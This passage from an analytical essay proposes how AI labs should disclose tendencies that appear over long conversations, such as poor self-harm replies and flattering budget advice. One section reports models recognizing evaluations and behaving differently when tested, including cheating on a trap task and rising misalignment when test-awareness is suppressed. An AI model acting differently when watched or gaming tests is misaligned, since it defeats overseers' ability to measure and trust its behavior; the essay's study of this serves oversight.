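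### When the model recognizes the test

A rate measured in a test applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this harder to assume.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means the readouts connect that awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

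The critique argues that the wording and the selection of results are too unclear to establish how common the awareness is. It also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The second objection is more serious for anyone who wants to use the published rates. A model that noticed a test might have behaved better than usual, or might have taken a reckless step because it thought nothing was real.

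Suppose such an audit found misbehavior in 3% of transcripts. If a share a of transcripts shows awareness, then

3% = a × r_aware + (1 − a) × r_unaware.

If the model was aware of being tested in 43% of transcripts and never misbehaved in those, the rate in the others would be 3%/0.57, or 5.3%. The rate in real use could be higher still, because models may recognize a test most easily when the scenario is extreme, and those could be the scenarios where an unsuspecting model would do the most harm. The 43% alone is therefore not enough to correct the measured rate. It also doesn't apply to the self-harm results, which come from a different set of tests.

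Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being tested didn't significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

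An informal experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one added line cut the model's cheating rate on a trap task from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour," which also hints at the test's purpose, so the two findings may be compatible. But Fable 5.2 could simply be more sensitive than the models OpenAI tested.

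Labs can directly measure how a model's internal representations of being tested affect its behavior. An earlier Anthropic system card, quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov, reports that suppressing one such representation moderately increased misaligned behavior, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, but they can add or remove a line about testing, as peralice did.

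Replaying real conversations should make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues found about as much evaluation awareness in replayed ChatGPT conversations as in real use. The replayed coding sessions for Astra matched real use less closely, perhaps because simulated tools are easier to recognize than a copied chat.

A lab testing for drift also needs to know when the model detects that it is being tested. If the model detects at turn 30 that Ana's messages follow a script, its reply at turn 50 may be more careful than any reply the real Ana would get, and the test would then understate the drift. Measuring test awareness separately at turns 1, 10 and 50 would at least show whether the three rates are comparable.

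## What should a useful disclosure contain?

A lab that has measured a tendency that appears only over the course of an interaction should publish a short entry covering what the model does, when and how often it does it, how much harm can result, and what the reader can do. Anthropic's September card covers much of this for Fable 5.1's conversations about self-harm, but it omits the number of turns, the number of conversations, and any advice to users.

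### What each reader has to decide

Longer documents haven't solved the problem. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in Anthropic's 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Labs would do better to choose what to include based on what people will do with it.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
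|---|---|---|
| Ana, in the conversation | Whether to start a new chat, turn memory off or ask a person | One or two sentences at the right moment, with advice that works |
| The maker of her planning app | Which safeguards to add | Conditions, configuration, and the rate with and without each safeguard |
| A researcher | What to replicate | The method, the sample size, the margin of error and the grader |
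| A regulator | Whether to act | Severity, the number of people exposed, when the lab knew and what it did |

No reader needs all of this. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one practitioner doubted that many people would read a full model card at work, and another thought the cards looked like summaries of academic papers. A lab could write each entry once and publish it in three layers. Ana would see one sentence in the app, with a link to a page for developers, which would link to the test data. All three layers should have the same identifier and figures, so that a developer who gets a worried email from Ana can find the entry behind the notice she saw.

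In its Fable 5.2 guide, Anthropic already tells developers to start with the section that matches what they observe, such as a turn that ends before the work is done. This lets developers look up a problem without knowing what researchers call it.

A lab could put these entries in its system card, without creating a new kind of document. The original model card had nine sections, which *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes as covering the model's version and release date, how its makers calculated each measurement, and what risks they foresaw. The lab would mainly need to add fields for the conversation history and for changes over time.

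### The fields of an entry

The entry should open by describing the behavior in words that would let a reader recognize it in a transcript, such as "approves a budget without noticing that the rent is missing" rather than "degraded calibration in extended contexts."

The disclosure should next state the conditions under which the behavior appeared: conversation length, memory, persona and topic. The lab should describe the earlier turns as well as count them, because the count alone can mislead. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) finds that what a user has confided earlier can affect a model's behavior, beyond the effect of how personal the current message is.

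A disclosure should treat persona with similar care. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models admit to being AI when asked. Longer descriptions of a role-play character made the models less likely to admit it, even when the description contained no instruction about how to answer. A developer who checked a system prompt only for instructions to deceive would miss this effect. A lab should write "not tested" for any of the four conditions it hasn't tested, because readers tend to take a missing line as good news.

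After the configuration, the disclosure should give the rate of the behavior, with a numerator, a denominator, an interval and a first-turn baseline. For Ana's budget, with invented figures, the line might read: "22 of 100 long, friendly chats (95% interval 15–31%), against 5 of 100 first messages (2–11%)." From this one line, a researcher can see how large the effect is and how sure the lab can be.

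To show how severe the behavior is, the lab should describe a typical failure and the worst one it found, and give the share of failures that were serious. It should also name its source of evidence, since a failure rate from deliberately hard tests supports different decisions than one from ordinary traffic. It should list what it changed to mitigate the behavior and which products have the change.

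Labs should test their advice to users like any other claim, and should not print the same tip under every entry. Starting a new chat is good advice for Ana, because the friendly history distorts the answer. But it could harm someone in crisis, because it also removes signs of risk that the model should consider.

The entry also needs the date the lab first had evidence of the behavior, and a history of revisions. Models change often, and researchers usually can't go back to see how an earlier one answered (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If a lab overwrites its old entries, nobody can later check whether Ana's bad advice in March matched a known problem.

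The last field is for what the lab doesn't know. Some harms build up in the user and never show in a transcript. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for tracking cognitive, developmental and emotional changes in people over long periods, because short tests can miss them. A lab that has measured only the model's replies should say so.

### The entry for Fable 5.1 and self-harm

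The table fills in these fields using Anthropic's account of its self-harm tests. The table's failure rates are 100% minus the published rates of appropriate or harmless responses.

| Field | What Anthropic published | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The model sometimes acknowledges that self-harm can bring relief, or validates fears about seeking help, while still discouraging self-harm | Whether these remarks explain most of the failures |
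| Conditions | Topic: suicide and self-harm. A simulated user steers toward a harmful outcome | Number of turns, memory setting, language of the conversations |
| Configuration | Final model, with thinking on and no production safeguards. API: no system prompt. Claude.ai: near-final prompt | How that prompt differed from the one at launch |
| Rate | API: 40% of conversations (± 14 points). Claude.ai: 6% (± 7 points) | Number of conversations, confidence level |
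| First-turn baseline | None. The nearest figure is 0.70% of single messages on the API, from different prompts | Rate for the same requests in a fresh chat |
| Severity | Reviewers' descriptions | Share of failures that were dangerous |
| Source of evidence | The lab's own tests before release, with experts reading transcripts | Results from real use |
| Mitigation | New wording in the claude.ai prompt, which partly helped. Apps on the API don't get it | Rate just before and after the new wording |
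| Advice | Developers should add comparable safeguards | Advice to users |
| Dates | Card published September 1, 2026 | Date first known, history of revisions |
| Unknowns | Sustaining a judgment over a long conversation needs more work | A list of what Anthropic didn't test |

Anthropic could fill in several of the blanks in an afternoon, because whoever ran the tests knows how many conversations there were and how long they lasted. The first-turn baseline and the share of failures at each severity level would take new work, but for severity, Anthropic's reviewers would only have to sort failures they have mostly read already.

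The date a lab first knew of a behavior can be hard to establish, so the lab should record the earliest related evidence and explain how it is related. Anthropic reported a related weakness in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, about three months before the September card. Even earlier, its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed a gap between single replies and conversations, with 98.6% on single requests involving clear risk and, as the previous section noted, 86% in conversations. The tests have changed since then, so these may not be the same weakness.

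The card also reports how often the fix causes unnecessary refusals, which belongs under mitigation. With the claude.ai prompt, the model refused 0.45% of harmless questions about the topic, compared with none on the API. A developer deciding whether to copy Anthropic's approach would want to know that the side effect is that small.

A fixed set of fields would also help the people who audit these documents, because a reviewer can spot an empty field in seconds but needs a day to find out that a 300-page card never mentions memory. One such audit, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compares how transparent and verifiable that card is with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

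### Which tendencies deserve an entry?

A lab that published every measurable effect of conversation history would bury the ones that matter. A simple rule for choosing could combine severity, rate and exposure:

score = w × N × (pₕ − p₀).

Here w is the severity weight and N is the number of people each month who meet the conditions. The probability of the behavior is pₕ with the history and p₀ without it. The rule uses the difference, pₕ − p₀, to leave out ordinary errors, which belong elsewhere in the card.

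Suppose a lab assigns a weight of 1 to a nuisance, 100 to a costly mistake and 10,000 to a possible threat to life, and publishes an entry when the score reaches one million. The figures in this example are invented.

| Tendency | w | N | pₕ − p₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant starts naming its favorite language | 1 | 500,000 | 60 points | 300,000 |
| Assistant overlooks the missing rent after a long, friendly chat | 100 | 100,000 | 17 points | 1,700,000 |
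| Assistant responds badly to a distressed user at turn 40 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 18 points | 9,000,000 |

The disclosure leaves out the favorite language, although it affects 300,000 people a month. It includes Ana's problem, which affects 17,000 people, and the late replies to distressed users, which affect 900.

The rule fails for a small lab. If only 50 distressed users a month reach turn 40, nine of them get a bad reply because of the conversation history, and the score is 90,000. The rule would leave those nine people unwarned, which is far too many, so any tendency in the most severe class should get an entry once the lab has credible evidence of it, whatever the score.

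N must count only people whose conversations resemble the test. If the 18 points came from deliberately hard conversations, multiplying them by the number of people who reach turn 40 would exaggerate the problem. For apps built on the API, the lab can't easily count the people affected and would have to ask developers or estimate.

The weights are moral judgments. Here, a bad reply to a person in crisis counts as much as a hundred missed rent payments. Plenty of people would want a larger ratio, and publishing the weights lets them argue for it. The lab should fix both the weights and the threshold before it sees the results, because otherwise it could tune them to exclude anything embarrassing. It should also group related behaviors. A lab that scored bakery budgets, café budgets and restaurant budgets separately might find that none reached the threshold of a million on its own.

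### What drug labels can teach

Drug makers have had to describe uncertain harms to worried readers for decades. In the EU, they sort side effects into frequency classes, from "very common" (at least 1 patient in 10) and "common" (from 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10) down to "very rare" (below 1 in 10,000). Another class, "not known", covers effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the data. Labs could use that class for tendencies they know only from user reports.

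Words such as "common" convey frequency poorly on their own. Peter Knapp and colleagues (2004) told some patients that constipation was a "common" side effect of their medicine and gave others a percentage. On average, the first group estimated their chance of getting it at 34%, and the second at 8%. A lab that uses such words to describe how often a behavior occurs should print the number beside the word.

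US drug labels often list the rate of each side effect beside the rate among patients who took a placebo. Some patients get headaches whether or not they take the drug, so the placebo rate serves as a baseline, as the first-turn rate does for a model. The labels also state that rates from one drug's trials can't be compared directly with rates from another's and may not match the rates seen in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI attach similar cautions to their own results.

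Labs should use frequency classes such as "very common" only for rates measured on representative traffic. A drug trial enrolls patients who have the disease, so its rates are some guide to a new patient's chances, even if she is older or sicker than the volunteers. Anthropic's 40%, however, comes from conversations in which a simulated user pushed toward harm. Calling the failure "very common" would suggest that nearly half of all distressed users get a bad reply, which the test doesn't show.

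The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a boxed warning at the top of a drug's label for the most serious risks. Its experience with antidepressants is a reason to be careful with such warnings. In 2004, the agency required one about suicidal thoughts and behavior in young patients. In the trials behind it, about 4% of patients on the drugs had such thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo. Christine Lu and colleagues at Harvard (2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by almost a third relative to the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about a fifth. They used these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Other researchers dispute whether poisonings are a good proxy, and the news coverage may have had more influence than the boxed warning.

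A blunt notice that an assistant is unreliable about self-harm could make someone stop talking to it and not turn to anyone else. A notice on this subject should begin with where to get help, and clinicians should write it.

### How much can a lab hold back, and for how long?

Security researchers handle dangerous details through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so users can install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing the affected company and product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. These announcements leave out technical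 details.

Within days of confirming an interaction-level tendency, a lab can publish a description of the behavior, the affected products, how often it occurs and the lab's advice. The lab can withhold transcripts of successful attacks and the exact prompts that wear down a safeguard for up to 90 days, but it should show them to vetted readers, such as outside evaluators and regulators, during that time. For self-harm, these readers should include clinicians, who can judge how bad the failures are. A lab that wants more than 90 days should have to persuade someone outside the company that the delay is justified.

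A tendency that gives an attacker nothing to exploit, such as overpraising bakeries, needs no delay at all.

A patch usually removes a software flaw, while retraining a model or changing its system prompt makes a behavior less frequent, and people can disagree about whether a rate of 6% is low enough. The fix may also reach only some users, as Anthropic's change to the claude.ai prompt did. The 90-day period should therefore continue until the lab has published a new rate for each affected configuration, even if the lab has already improved the behavior in its own app.

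### Keeping the entry up to date

An entry describes one version of a model, and newer versions soon replace it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, 69 days after publishing the card for Fable 5.1.

Old scores are a poor guide to new versions. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, and worded the prompts three ways. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with the 2.2 points they estimated chance alone would produce. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse, so a customer couldn't assume that the newer model was safer.

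They propose a "longitudinal model card", which adds these fields to each score:

- the exact version of the model
- a digital fingerprint of the test questions
- the prompt wordings
- the date of the test
- the score of the previous release, and the change since then
- the change that chance alone would produce
- whether the change is large enough to require a new audit

Most of these fields would work unchanged in an interaction-level entry. The fingerprint is especially useful because it lets readers see immediately whether two scores come from the same test.

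One field on the card needs correcting. It calls for an audit when a score moves by more than chance would allow, and Fan and colleagues calculated a limit of 3.3 points for their own data. That limit applies to the average of 40 comparisons, and a single comparison is much noisier. If chance typically moves one score by 2.2 points, roughly one score in four would move by more than 3.3 points even if nothing had changed. A lab should calculate the limit for the comparison it is making, which would be around 20 points with about 50 self-harm conversations per model.

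The card also covers only change between releases, and every test behind it used a single prompt. An interaction-level entry has to track the gap between early and late turns as well. Suppose the old version missed the rent in 5% of first messages and 22% of long, friendly chats, and the new version misses it in 2% and 22%. A card that recorded only the first-message rate would show an improvement, even though the gap had grown from 17 percentage points to 20.

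Fan and colleagues recommend retesting after every materially new release, which they define as any change to the model's weights, size, training recipe, or the way it receives text. For a product like Ana's, the lab should also retest after changes to the system prompt, the memory feature or the safeguards. It should update the disclosure if new evidence moves the rate outside the published interval or shows that failures are more serious than the lab thought. When a lab replaces a model, it should mark the old entry "not retested on the new version" until it has a result.

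OpenAI has updated a system card to reflect a change in its product. Its October 2025 addendum on distressed users came out 24 days after the update it covered, and it identified the comparison version by its date, August 15. An entry with fixed fields would be quicker to revise than a whole addendum, so a lab could reasonably aim to publish the revision on the day of the change.

### Do people act on what they are shown?

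A lab could show users what is happening inside the model during a conversation, instead of describing a tendency in advance. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn tried this with 246 people and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026).

They chose six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each one, they found a direction v inside the model, much as other researchers did for the Assistant Axis, by comparing answers that showed the trait with answers that showed its opposite. When a user sent a message, they took the activations a at its last piece of text, just before the model replied, and calculated

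s = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

A high s for sycophancy means the model is in a state that usually precedes a flattering reply.

All participants first chatted for ten minutes with no display. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups for a second ten-minute chat. The control group of 81 saw only a list of the traits, 85 people saw a chart calculated once from the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that changed with every message, next to a record of how each trait had moved. Participants rated the traits before and after chatting, and the researchers measured how far the ratings were from the model's scores.

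Without a display, talking to the model didn't help people predict it. In the first chat, their average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for a helpful assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character. In the second chat, the predictions of people with either chart were closer to the scores than the control group's, by 0.36 standard deviations. People with the changing chart did better than people with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. These effects are modest. Someone with a chart would do better than someone without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only the control group grew more confident that they could predict the model.

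The study's accuracy measure weakens the result, because the researchers marked participants against the same scores that the charts displayed. A participant who trusted the chart would do well even if the chart was wrong. Karny and colleagues answer that participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't copy a single reading, but a general impression of the chart would have been enough to do well.

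One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top mark for empathy, while the model's score was negative on every turn. The researchers count that as a large error, but the participant was describing the words on the screen, which are what comfort or hurt a user. The researchers had found that their scores closely matched the strength of the trait that a prompt asked for, but a check against people's judgments of the replies would have been more convincing.

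The study also measured what people believed about the model, not whether they acted on those beliefs. Participants had no budget at stake and no reason to start a new chat. A lab could test whether the notice changes behavior by showing it to a random half of eligible users in its own product and counting how many in each group ask for a second opinion.

Evidence on user behavior has to come from other products. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious sites, but 70% of its warnings about a site's security certificate. So users do heed some warnings, but how often depends heavily on the type of warning.

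The closest parallel to a break reminder comes from online gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a casino that began showing a message after 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. After the change, about nine times as many players stopped at that point, but that was still only around 1 in 100. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's break reminders, it didn't say how many people take the break. If chat users resemble the gamblers, a general reminder will get very few of them to stop, and a lab shouldn't count it as a mitigation until it has measured the effect.

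### Too many warnings, too many decimals

People tend to stop reading notices when they see too many. In hospitals, doctors override between half and nearly all of the safety alerts in prescribing software, depending on the study, often because the alert doesn't apply to the patient. Labs should therefore show fewer notices and time them better. Ana should see a notice when she pastes a budget into a long, friendly chat, rather than a general caution every evening. It could say, "Long chats can make feedback on plans too positive. For a second opinion, ask again in a new chat with memory off." Everything else can stay on the developer page.

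Reported numbers can also mislead. Anthropic's failure rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, 6% plus or minus 7 points, implies a range that extends to an impossible minus 1%. If the test had 50 conversations and three failed, a method suited to small samples gives a range of about 2% to 16%. Fable 5's score of 100% on the same test doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is worse, because chance could easily produce a difference between zero failures and three.

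Changing the grader can move a score much more than chance does. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports a rate of 94% in self-harm conversations, up from 64% for Opus 4.6, and attributes the rise to updated graders. The September card gave Mythos 5 a rate of 54% on the API. Nobody can tell how much of this change came from the models without a record of which grader and which conversations produced each figure.

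A lab can still disclose the figures despite these concerns. It can write "about 4 in 10 test conversations" for Ana, give developers the range, and record the grader's version for researchers. It should avoid decimal places that the sample can't support.

### What it costs a small lab

The cost of computing isn't the main obstacle. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes. In a 50-turn conversation with messages of about 200 tokens each, the model rereads everything at each turn, so it reads about 500,000 tokens and writes 10,000. If the same model also plays the user, the whole conversation costs about $8.80, before any discount for rereading the same text.

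About 60 conversations in each condition would usually be enough to detect Ana's 17-point effect. The long conversations would cost roughly $530, and the fresh chats would cost almost nothing. Detecting a 3-point effect would take over a thousand conversations in each condition and cost more than $9,000. Small labs testing their own small models would pay less.

People's time is more expensive. Checking the grader's verdict on 120 replies, at ten minutes each, takes 20 hours, and for self-harm the checker should be a clinician. Small labs have less to report under the inclusion rule because fewer users mean fewer entries. They can also write "not tested" in most fields at no cost, which is more useful to a developer than saying nothing. Larger labs could help by publishing their test histories and graders for common tendencies such as flattery, so that a company of ten people doesn't have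 to create its own. If a small lab's product invites people to confide in it, the only cost the lab can't avoid is testing for the gravest harms.

### Can a description make itself true?

Language models learn from internet text, which includes descriptions of language models. If that text contains hundreds of reports that Claude relaxes its limits in long conversations, a future Claude might learn that this is how Claude behaves.

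Some evidence supports the worry. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with extra documents about AI systems that misbehave, and the models misbehaved more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately added a large amount of such text. A few dozen entries would add little to the stories about rogue machines already online.

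A lab can also keep the entries out of its own training data by putting a unique string of characters in each one. Test designers often do this so that developers can find and remove their files. Other companies might ignore the string, but their models should be less likely to imitate a description of Claude. An entry that describes the intended behavior along with the failure also gives a model something better to learn from than a list of faults.

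In-product notices raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the app inserts the notice into the conversation, the model reads it too, and a line about flattery after thirty turns might make the model either harsher or more flattering with Ana. The app should show the notice on her screen and keep it out of the model's context.
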